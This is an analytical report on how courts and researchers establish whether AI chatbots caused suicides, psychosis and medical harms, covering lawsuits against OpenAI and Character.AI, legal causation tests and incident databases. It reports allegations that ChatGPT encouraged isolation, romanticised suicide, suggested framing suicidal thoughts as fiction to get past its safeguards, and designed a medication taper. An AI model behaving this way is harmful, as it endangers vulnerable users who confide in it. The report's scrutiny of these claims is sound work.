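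Different methods give conflicting evidence on whether chatbots increase or reduce suicidal thoughts. In one survey, heavy users have more suicidal thoughts, while some Replika users credit the app with stopping theirs and a few patients in Nigeria blame a chatbot for making theirs worse. Chatbots could help some people and harm others, so a trial large enough to measure suicidal thoughts should report who got better and who got worse, as well as the average effect.

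## Causation in the lawsuits

A court has to decide each case on the evidence the two sides present and, unlike researchers, can't wait for a better study. Dozens of users and bereaved families are suing OpenAI in the United States. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, negligence and wrongful death claims over chatbots will probably depend on causation. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided, after hearing evidence, whether a chatbot caused a user's psychosis or suicide.

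### What a complaint is evidence of

Plaintiffs probably quote chat messages accurately in their complaints, because the company can check the quotes against its own copy, but they choose which messages to include.

In November 2025, lawyers asked California's courts to group several ChatGPT cases together. In their memorandum, which is attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), they wrote that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". This is a claim of general causation, and they gave no source for it. The next sentence, about humanlike design, has a footnote citing a pilot study of chatbots meant to ease the distress of young cancer patients. A request to group cases doesn't have to prove general causation, and this one shouldn't be cited as proof of it.

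Complaints often try to rule out other explanations in advance. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents many of the plaintiffs, describes Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old who died by suicide in April 2026, as healthy, with no history of mental health problems. It adds that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. This is relevant evidence, but everyone around a teenager can miss his distress. For example, in Psychiatric Times' *The Trial of ChatGPT* (2025), the psychiatrist Steven Hyler writes that Adam Raine, the American 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI, had told his therapist that he had no suicidal thoughts.

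When a company asks for an early dismissal, the judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy. A decision to let the case proceed is therefore no evidence that the chatbot caused the harm.

### But-for cause and substantial factors

The basic legal test, but-for cause, is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct. The alleged wrong determines the counterfactual. If a family claims that ChatGPT was too sycophantic, the court has to imagine a less sycophantic ChatGPT rather than a world without chatbots. If the claim is that OpenAI failed to warn users, the court has to imagine the same chatbot with a warning. Mathias's father made this second kind of claim when he said that his son "wouldn't have touched it" had he known of a risk (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco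 Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). A jury would have to decide whether a 15-year-old who used ChatGPT for schoolwork would have heeded a warning.

A plaintiff can satisfy the but-for test and still admit that there were other causes. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. The complaint in one resulting lawsuit, quoted by Courthouse News, describes "a delusional world that Mr. Soelberg was more than ready to believe" and also alleges that the deaths would not have occurred but for his relationship with the chatbot.

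In California, where most of the ChatGPT cases are pending, juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The state's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that was more than remote or trivial. It need not be the only cause. The test usually still requires but-for causation, meaning that the same harm would not have happened without the conduct.

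The main exception to the but-for test applies when two causes were each enough to produce the harm on their own, such as a chatbot and an online forum that both encouraged it on the same night. Neither would be held responsible under a strict but-for test, but a jury can hold both responsible under the substantial-factor test.

### Foreseeability and suicide

Even if a defendant's conduct made a difference, the link to the harm must be close and foreseeable enough to justify liability. Lawyers call this requirement proximate cause. It is partly a judgment about responsibility, which epidemiological studies cannot settle. OpenAI relied on foreseeability in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty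 to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. Both arguments leave open whether he would have carried out the shooting without ChatGPT.

A superseding cause is a later event, such as another person's independent act, that relieves the defendant of liability for the harm. Courts traditionally treated suicide as one because they regarded it as the person's own choice. They made exceptions where the defendant had a duty to keep the person safe, as a hospital does, or had caused the mental state that led to the death. A California appeals court held in 1960 that a defendant could be liable for negligently causing a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable suicidal impulse.

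Under this rule, the cause of a user's mental state matters legally as well as medically. A family whose son became suicidal only after months of using a chatbot can try to use the 1960 exception. If he was already suicidal, the family may have to argue instead that the company had a duty to protect him because it could see the danger.

### How experts try to prove causation

In injury cases involving drugs or chemicals, the plaintiff normally has to prove both general and specific causation, usually through expert witnesses. For general causation, experts review the research, often using the Bradford Hill viewpoints. For specific causation, many use differential etiology, in which they list the possible causes of the plaintiff's illness and rule out alternatives until the suspected cause is the most likely one left.

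A judge can keep such testimony from the jury. In federal court, the side offering an expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. California judges similarly exclude speculation. Differential etiology tends to fail in two situations:

- The expert has no good evidence that the exposure can cause the illness at all, so it should not have been on the list.
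- The expert leaves a serious rival on the list without explaining why it is not enough by itself.

The second problem helped defeat one of the Lipitor test cases. The plaintiff had other risk factors for diabetes, including her weight and family history. Her expert could not adequately explain why she would not have developed the disease without the drug, and in 2018 a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of that testimony. But in a 2015 case about a diabetes drug and bladder cancer, a California appeals court held that an expert could leave aside alternative causes for which there was no substantial evidence.

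The Lipitor problem would be severe for Ms. A, the woman searching for her dead brother, because an expert could not rule out her lost sleep, stimulant or mood disorder as causes. Since the law accepts that one injury can have several causes, the expert could instead try to show that without the chatbot's replies, the other causes would not have been enough that night. That would be a better use of the method, but there is no established way to show this.

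Some psychiatrists have been less cautious in print. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a forensic psychiatry journal, discusses a teenager's suicide and concludes that the harm of putting engagement before safety "speaks for itself". An expert who said this in court would probably be asked which other causes they had considered.

### "More likely than not" and a relative risk of 2

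A plaintiff in a civil case has to show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not, meaning a probability above 50%. This standard measures something different from the one used in science, although it is often described as lower. The usual 5% significance level limits how often researchers will report an effect when none exists. It is not the probability that an effect is real, and it doesn't apply to any particular patient.

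Suppose a very large study found that heavy chatbot use multiplied the risk of psychosis by 1.5, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 1.6. If the study were free of bias, scientists would consider general causation very well established. But the probability of causation for an average patient would be at least 33%, which isn't enough on its own to show that it exceeds 50%. A small study might find a relative risk of 3, with an interval from 0.8 to 11. Reviewers would rightly call that result inconclusive, even though its best estimate corresponds to a probability of causation of 67%.

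Some courts have therefore looked for a relative risk above 2, where the formula passes 50%. The best-known example is the litigation over Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that parents blamed for birth defects. In 1995 a federal appeals court in California required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk, because the experts had no other way to connect the drug to the individual children's birth defects. The Texas Supreme Court took a similar approach two years later.

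Other courts have treated the relative risk as one piece of evidence. In 1992 the New Jersey Supreme Court declined to make a relative risk of 2 a strict requirement in the case of an asbestos worker with colon cancer, where the figure was about 1.5. That seems the better rule, because the formula gives a minimum probability for an average exposed patient, while a plaintiff may have individual evidence such as a chat log. A log could raise the probability if it shows that the user acted on the chatbot's specific suggestion, or lower it if the delusion was fully formed before the first chat.

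No study has yet measured a relative risk for chatbots and psychotic illness, so the threshold is not much help to either side. The survey of young adults did not measure psychotic illness, so putting its odds ratio of 2.56 into the formula would give a meaningless figure of 61%.

### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the Raines' son Adam began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024. He died on 11 April 2025.

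Adam's parents allege that he came to confide in ChatGPT about his mental health, and that it systematically isolated him from his loved ones and became his "suicide coach", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Hyler counts more than 200 mentions of suicide in the court filings, and writes that the chatbot helped Adam get around its safeguards by suggesting that he present his thoughts as fiction. The parents also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, according to Fortune (2025).

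A complete log could confirm much of this chain, including what the chatbot wrote and whether it was the first to mention fiction. OpenAI's records could show what its systems detected and when. But the log can't establish whether Adam withdrew from his family because of the replies. Hyler describes Adam's parents as attentive, so the replies may have mattered less by driving him away from his parents than by giving him somewhere to hide his thoughts. The log also can't establish what he would have done if ChatGPT had ended the conversation. He might have told someone, done nothing that night, or opened a different chatbot.

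The family's lawyer told Fortune that the case would put on trial whether OpenAI rushed a dangerous version to market. Proving that it did would help establish negligence, but proving causation would also require showing that a slower release would have produced a chatbot that answered Adam differently, and that those answers would have changed what happened to him.

### How OpenAI answered

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that a full reading of the chat history shows that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports two of OpenAI's reasons: that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it that for several years before using it he had significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts.

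The referrals do not offset harmful replies elsewhere in the same log, since a person can ignore the referrals and act on the harmful replies. But if Adam did not act on more than 100 referrals, another one probably would not have saved him, which weakens any version of the family's case that depends on ChatGPT having made too few. ChatGPT might have saved him by ending the conversation or alerting his parents, and the referrals are little evidence against that.

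His earlier suicidal thoughts are a serious alternative explanation, but they don't rule out a contribution from the chatbot. Injury law generally holds defendants responsible for harming people who were already vulnerable, as long as the harm would not have happened anyway. Suicidal thoughts are far more common than suicide. Something usually has to change before a person with long-standing suicidal thoughts dies by suicide, though the change may be an event at school, a change in an illness, or something nobody identifies.

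Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT and that its liability was limited. Misuse can reduce or defeat a product claim, especially if the company could not have foreseen it. But misuse does not rule out causation by the chatbot, because a user's misuse and a product's replies can both be necessary for a harm. OpenAI will also find it harder to blame Adam for using the fictional framing if the chatbot proposed it. A limit on liability affects who pays for a harm and does not determine whether the chatbot contributed to it.

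*Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death*, a law firm's guide, notes that after the lawsuit, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for signs of distress in teenagers. This suggests that a different design was feasible, but it doesn't show that the design would have prevented this death.

### Where the Raine case stands

On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge approved grouping 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', and paused them until a new judge took over. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. By December the group had 33 lawsuits, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal. He does not appear to have ruled on causation.

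A central dispute so far is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI calls it a service, which would protect the company from strict product liability. Under strict liability, a plaintiff must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. So the families would still have to prove causation even if the courts ruled that ChatGPT is a product.

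Grouping the cases could let one judge assess the evidence on general causation for all of them. But the cases involve both suicide and psychosis, and evidence that chatbots can cause one would not prove that they can cause the other. Each plaintiff would also still have to prove specific causation.

### Character.AI and the suits of November 2025

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, and Google in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, she alleged that he became addicted to the app, that his mental health declined significantly, and that he died less than a year after he started using it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida rejected Character Technologies' argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbots and let most of the claims proceed, according to ABC7 News'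 *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* (2025).

The judge also wrote that the harmful interactions "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. This was not a finding of but-for causation, because the judge was deciding whether the app could count as a product and was assuming that Garcia's allegations were true. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury will examine what caused Sewell's death.

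Hyler considers access to lethal means the decisive factor in Sewell's case, and the chatbot's romantic dialogue only part of the context. Focusing on access makes sense for prevention, but it doesn't settle legal causation. If the access and the dialogue were both necessary for his death, as they could have been, each was a but-for cause.

Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. Relatives filed four over suicides or other deaths, and three people sued over harm to themselves. One of the three was Allan Brooks, who had come to believe in his levitation formula. Hyler reports that Brooks's friends saw him smoking more cannabis and sleeping less during those weeks. OpenAI's experts will presumably present both as alternative causes, while Brooks's experts could argue that excitement about the formula caused the sleeplessness and perhaps the cannabis use. Dated messages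 and friends' memories of when each change began could help settle which came first.

The parents of Zane Shamblin allege a longer causal chain. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), they claim that ChatGPT encouraged him to isolate himself, that isolation made him psychologically dependent on it, and that dependency led to severe depression. He died after a four-hour conversation in which the chatbot allegedly romanticised suicide. Each added step makes the whole chain less likely. If isolation, dependency and depression each had an 80% chance of following from the step before, the chance that all three did would be 51%. At 70% each, it would be 34%. But the last conversation could have influenced him even if the earlier links failed, so a low probability for the whole chain doesn't mean that the chatbot probably made no difference.

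### The suits of 2026

More complaints followed in 2026, alleging a wider range of harms. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that in July a Californian with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had deepened his existing delusions. He has to prove that ChatGPT made his illness worse, which is more plausible on present evidence than a claim that a chatbot made a healthy person psychotic. But he still has to separate the chatbot's effect from the normal course of bipolar disorder.

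The executor of Soelberg's mother's estate is suing in state court over her killing, and a separate federal suit concerns his own death. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge refused to pause the federal suit because the state proceedings would not resolve all of its claims. Separating the cases also makes sense causally, because a chatbot that reinforced Soelberg's belief that his mother was an enemy could have contributed to the killing even if he would have died by suicide anyway.

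Mathias Habib's family sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT introduced dark existential ideas unprompted after he mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. The count means little by itself, because these words are ordinary in discussions of Greek and Roman ethics. It would be more informative to know who first connected philosophy with death, and whether Mathias had expressed similar thoughts to anyone before. The family also alleges that he asked the chatbot whether he should kill himself, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services.

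That same week, eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims. States can often win a case about deceptive claims without proving that the deception injured a particular person. A court could therefore find that OpenAI misled the public without finding that ChatGPT caused anyone's psychosis.

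### A death after a change in medication

Another lawsuit from October 2026 alleges a more concrete route to harm. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy claim that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to taper off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. She died earlier that year.

Doctors already know that stopping anti-seizure drugs can bring seizures back and that seizures can kill, so her parents don't need a new epidemiological study to show that the last part of the chain is possible. As with the man who poisoned himself with bromide, the effect of the advice depends on a physical change that doctors can measure. Pharmacy records, remaining tablets and any blood tests could show whether she reduced her dose, and the log could show whether the dates matched the schedule.

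The first part of the chain could still be hard to prove. If she had already decided to stop the drug, ChatGPT may have influenced only how fast she stopped. The right comparison might then be a doctor-supervised taper, which also carries some risk of seizures. If she would otherwise have stayed on the full dose, the case for causation is much stronger.

In another medical case, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism (a blockage in the arteries of the lungs), according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. His claim depends on what a doctor would have found and done at an earlier visit. Courts often face this question in lawsuits over doctors' missed diagnoses, so his experts can use familiar methods.

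### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

The closest precedent for a trial about a chatbot and mental health is a social media case. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that verdicts in California and New Mexico in March 2026 held major platforms liable for harms to young users. The California case, in Los Angeles, was against YouTube and Meta, which owns Instagram. It was a bellwether, a test case that helps the parties judge what thousands of similar claims might be worth.

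The plaintiff, a young woman known in court as K.G.M., argued that features designed to hold her attention had damaged her mental health. Meta argued that she had serious difficulties at home and had been struggling before she used Instagram. The jury had to decide whether the companies' conduct was a substantial factor in her harm, so it could accept that her home life contributed to that harm and still find for her.

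The verdict shows that a jury can find causation in a case with many possible causes. It is much weaker evidence that social media causes mental illness in general. Jurors heard about one woman, only had to find causation more likely than not, and did not have to publish their reasoning. In a California civil trial, nine of twelve votes are enough. California appeals often take more than a year, and no appellate court appears to have ruled on the verdict by early December 2026.

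Chatbot plaintiffs have one advantage over K.G.M. A social media company can argue that other people's posts caused the harm, but a chatbot's words come from the company's own system. The plaintiffs still have to show that those words changed the outcome.

### What a lawsuit can uncover

Once a case gets past the early motions, each side can demand evidence from the other. The lawyers who asked for the California cases to be grouped expected terabytes of data and sworn testimony from company employees, experts and other witnesses. A plaintiff could obtain the exact model version, the hidden instructions, the stored memories that shaped the replies, and any warnings from the company's detection systems. Internal safety tests might show how a more cautious version answered similar messages.

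OpenAI can also demand evidence, including medical records, messages to friends and testimony from relatives. Families may find this painful, but it provides the information on sleep, drugs and earlier illness that news stories usually lack. Few procedures other than a lawsuit could produce both a full record of the exposure and a detailed history of the person, and then let opposing experts challenge each other's interpretations.

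A lawsuit is not a neutral investigation, because each side pays its own experts and seeks evidence that helps its case. People who sue are also not typical chatbot users. Much of the evidence may never become public, because judges often let companies keep internal documents and user data confidential.

A settlement before trial can keep evidence about causation from the public, because experts may never testify in public and the terms may stop a family from discussing what it learned. A payment is also weak evidence that the chatbot contributed to the harm. Suppose a company believes it has a 20% chance of losing $50 million at trial, and that the trial would cost $5 million. Settling for up to $15 million would make financial sense even though the company expects to win. Companies may also settle the cases with the most damaging logs and fight the others, in which case public verdicts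 would understate how often chatbots contribute to harm.

A settlement can make evidence public. Minnesota's 1998 agreement with the tobacco industry required the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents, which researchers still use. A chatbot settlement could similarly give independent researchers access to safety tests and, if users or their families consent, complete logs. The company would not have to admit that it caused anyone's death.

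## What incident databases record and leave out

Much of the evidence from lawsuits stays confidential, so researchers who want to count or compare chatbot harms usually start with public incident databases. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, which a non-profit runs with contributors' help, and the OECD's AI incident monitor. Most of the material in both comes from the news.

### How a case becomes an entry

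By mid-2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (Mengesha and colleagues). Anyone can submit a source, but 123 named people made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions. Human editors decide whether a source describes a new incident or adds to an existing one, following the rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). A news article or court filing is a "report", and an incident is the editors' short summary of the event behind one or more reports. Editors file a later lawsuit over the same event under the same incident. The death of a 16-year-old ChatGPT user, evidently Adam Raine, is recorded as one incident from April 2025 with eight reports.

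Editors should include an event only if the harm probably would not have happened "in substantially the same way" without the AI system. This is easy to judge when a lawyer files a brief with invented citations. For a psychosis or a suicide, it requires establishing specific causation, which nobody can do from a few news articles. The wording also lets in cases where the chatbot only supplied the theme. A delusion about ChatGPT could not have taken the same form without ChatGPT, even if the person would have been just as ill.

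Atherton and McGregor write that the database records allegations without adjudicating them, and that an entry's title is not a finding of technical causation. An entry therefore shows that somebody publicly blamed a chatbot and that an editor found the account credible enough to record.

The OECD relies on software for nearly every step of recording incidents. Its news supplier processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, one OpenAI model discards groups that look irrelevant. A larger model labels the rest as incidents, where harm occurred, or hazards, where it plausibly could. Another model writes the title, summary and harm type from three of the articles, and checks whether to merge the entry with similar ones. By mid-2026 the monitor had recorded 9,218 incidents,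 about six times as many as the AI Incident Database.

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. This limit suits a factory accident better than a chatbot case, which can return to the news months later. Adam Raine's death was reported when his parents sued and again three months later when OpenAI replied, so the monitor's software could count it as several events.

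### What the automated text says about causes

The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* is an entry about the search of Danish psychiatric records. Its label comes with an automated explanation that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". Yet Aarhus University stressed that the study does not document a direct causal relationship, and the university's summary mentions suicidal thoughts but no suicides. The automated explanation also mentions legal actions, so the suicides probably come from other cases in the same news coverage.

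The OECD marks this text as AI-generated and does not verify the news reports it is based on. But the OECD's definition of an incident requires that an AI system "directly or indirectly" led to harm, so a model generating a justification for classifying an event as an incident will tend to describe the AI system as a cause.

In another entry, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises*, the wording varies from article to article. Most of the articles date from the last days of December 2025, and many retell one *Wall Street Journal* story about psychiatrists' concerns. In the automated text for one retelling, chatbot use is "associated with" the harms. In the text for another, based on the same evidence from the psychiatrists, their observations and the reported cases "establish a causal link".

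The entry also includes a separate case of a man who became anxious after relying on the chatbot DeepSeek, and a guide to ChatGPT's new app features, which the software classified as involving no harm. Counting entries would make all of this one incident, and counting articles would turn one newspaper story into dozens of reports.

The AI Incident Database also uses software to assign some labels. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a language model tool that sorts the database's incidents by type of risk and severity. One field the tool fills in gives the main cause of the risk as presented in the reports, and for chatbot cases it may read "AI". This field summarizes how the reports described the incident, but a researcher could easily mistake it for a finding about what caused the incident.

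### From two harms to 110,025

Mengesha and colleagues tested whether such databases can show if a harm is becoming more common. In their case study, they compared 2024 with 2025 for how often American users sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them.

A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Its estimate of harmful conversations rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Six of the 2025 entries concerned individuals, three described safety tests, and three were composites, which combine many cases or describe a general pattern. Two of the composites accounted for almost all of the 2025 estimate. One was about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other was about chatbot characters that seemed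 designed to promote harms such as suicide. Neither counted conversations in which a chatbot had failed a suicidal user.

The first composite appears to be the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253*, which covers "large-scale mental health crises" among ChatGPT users. It is dated 27 October 2025, the day OpenAI published its estimates. A graph of harms by date would therefore show a sudden spike that day, although the only new event was the announcement. Under the October 2026 guide, editors should file an aggregate study as an "issue" instead of an incident if it identifies no particular case, so they might treat such an entry differently today.

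The same search of the OECD's monitor gave eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed composites and duplicates, one individual case remained from 2024 and three from 2025. The apparent tenfold increase came almost entirely from repeated and general news coverage. If cases were equally likely in both years, at least three of the four would fall in 2025 about 31% of the time.

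### Are chatbots becoming safer per conversation?

Because the databases held so few cases, Mengesha and colleagues based their main estimate on other figures. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate how many Americans used any chatbot each week. Their figure grows from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. Multiply by 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate of the share of users whose conversations in a given week include signs of suicidal planning or intent.
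3. Multiply by the share of such conversations in which the chatbot replies badly. Using OpenAI's tests of its own models, they put this at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | about 3 times |
| Conversations with an undesired reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | about 1.7 times |
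| Share with an undesired reply | 60% | 33% | about 0.56 times |

They classify the trend as "mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each exposure does less harm. Separating exposure from harm per exposure improves on counting news stories, because the 1.7-fold rise alone would suggest that chatbots had become more dangerous.

However, the first two steps do not affect the last row of the table, because any error in the number of users or in the 0.15% changes both rows above it by the same factor and cancels out. The conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore depends entirely on OpenAI's grades for its own models, not on either incident database.

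Those grades come from what OpenAI called challenging conversations, so the failure rate in ordinary ones may be lower. OpenAI published no grades for models older than GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, so the 60% for the first months of that year is a guess. The calculation also applies ChatGPT's grades to its competitors. If competitors made up 40% of use in 2025 and their chatbots did not improve, the share of undesired replies would fall only to 44%, and the number of such replies would rise 2.2-fold.

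The threefold rise in exposure also depends on an assumption. Nobody measured how many people discussed suicide with chatbots in 2024. The calculation assumes that the share of users who did so was always 0.15%, so estimated exposure rises only as fast as the number of users. If the share had grown from 0.10% to 0.15%, exposure would have risen 4.5-fold.

Mengesha and colleagues put the probability of "mitigating" at 58.6%, with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". These figures depend on rough guesses about the error in each estimate. The method also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although both estimates contain the same user numbers. Because the method compares whole years, it cannot detect a brief episode such as the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025.

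This case study defines harm as a bad reply, whose effect can range from none to terrible depending on the user. The number of bad replies could rise by 70% while the number of people who hurt themselves fell.

### A check against self-driving cars

For self-driving cars, researchers can compare the news-based record with a much more complete one. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared these reports with entries in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

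The database recorded up to four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also used each series to sort months into phases such as "rapid expansion", and the two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance (a kappa of 0.06).

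The comparison is somewhat unfair to the database, which includes some incidents from outside California and some involving Teslas that a human driver was supervising. The database is also meant to record notable harm, while the state counts minor bumps. A list of newsworthy crashes could track serious injuries fairly well even if it tracks total collisions badly, but the study didn't test this.

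There is little reason to expect news stories to track chatbot harms any better. A crash happens at a known time and place and obviously involves a car, whereas a psychosis may develop over months before a relative looks at the person's phone and sees the chatbot conversations. There is also no complete record of chatbot harms against which to check the news coverage.

Adjusting for mileage reverses the trend in the car crash figures. Mengesha and colleagues report that companies filed 537 crash reports with the federal road safety agency in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. But they estimate that driverless miles rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 crashes per million miles. The 2025 mileage is partly extrapolated, but miles rose so much more than crashes that the rate would still have fallen if the estimate were moderately too high.

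### What each method would need

The table compares the information that causal methods need with what the two databases record and what a typical drug safety form, such as the FDA's MedWatch form, has room for.

| Information | Why it matters | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | Drug safety form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Rerunning a log, comparing products | Product or model, if sources name it | Only if in the summary | Product, strength and often batch |
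| Amount and dates of use | Timing, case-crossover studies | No field | No field | Dose, start and stop dates |
| Date of onset | Order of events, effects of product changes | One incident date, sometimes that of a lawsuit | Dates of articles | Date of the event |
| Earlier illness | Reverse causation, a worsening illness | No field | No field | Medical history |
| Other causes | Naranjo and WHO-UMC assessments | No field | No field | Other drugs and conditions |
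| Verified outcome | Every method | Alleged harm, with sources | Harm type chosen by software | Reporter's description, sometimes with tests |
| Course after stopping | Dechallenge and rechallenge | No field | No field | Specific questions about both |
| Links between duplicates | Any count of cases | Editors combine reports | Software combines events | Case numbers and duplicate checks |
| Denominator | Rates and relative risks | None | None | None |

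Neither database was designed to assess causes, so these gaps don't mean that either has failed at its purpose. The AI Incident Database keeps the full text of its sources, where a researcher may occasionally find a diagnosis or a date of first use. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty is unavoidable.

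In principle, a drug safety form is much better than an incident database, but reporters leave many of its boxes empty, as tests of AI assessors on the Naranjo scale showed. A chatbot form should therefore let people distinguish "no", "unknown" and "nobody asked". Otherwise a patient whose doctor never asked about sleep will look the same as one who slept well.

The form would also need questions that no drug form contains. A chatbot's "dose" is partly what it wrote, so an assessor would want to know whether it endorsed the belief, who raised the idea first, and whether a complete log exists. If the reporter can give only the brand name, the company's records could supply the model version, provided the report includes the dates of use.

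### What the law requires companies to report

Several laws now require companies to report AI incidents, but they would bring few individual chatbot cases to the public's attention.

| Law | Who reports | Would one user's suicide or psychosis count? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems | Yes, but most chatbots are not high-risk systems | No duty to publish reports |
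| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Possibly | No duty to publish reports |
| California SB 53 | A few frontier developers | Almost certainly not | No duty to publish reports |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | A few frontier developers | Almost certainly not | No duty to publish reports |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Only as part of a yearly count of crisis referrals | Yearly figures |

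Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires reports of deaths and serious harm to health, but only from high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes areas such as employment, education and migration, so it usually leaves out chatbots that people confide in. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* describes the September 2025 draft guidance on making these reports.

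The EU has since delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the December date applies to Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which contain the definition of a high-risk system. Article 73 is in a later chapter, but it covers hardly any systems until that definition applies.

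Article 55 is more relevant to ChatGPT. It requires makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the office now also exclusively supervises systems whose provider made the underlying model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. The office could therefore learn of a user's death.

The EU AI Act counts an incident as serious only if the AI system directly or indirectly led to the harm. The company therefore has to judge causation before it reports, and it has an interest in finding no link. Drug safety rules largely avoid this problem by treating every unprompted report as a suspected reaction.

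The California and New York laws on frontier developers are narrower. Mengesha and colleagues describe them as covering only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over an AI system. A thousand separate cases of psychosis would probably not qualify, even if one model had contributed to all of them.

California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and to publish it. From July 2027, they must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and the office must publish the data. These counts will be useful for understanding safeguards but hard to interpret as evidence about harm. If a company's referrals rise from 20,000 to 50,000, its users may be in greater distress, or its chatbot may be offering help sooner.

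### Designing a better reporting system

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a government system that requires developers to report incidents and allows users to do so. Georgetown University's research centre CSET has likewise proposed combining compulsory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public. A mixed system makes sense for chatbots because the company has the messages and knows the model version, while the family knows how the person was sleeping.

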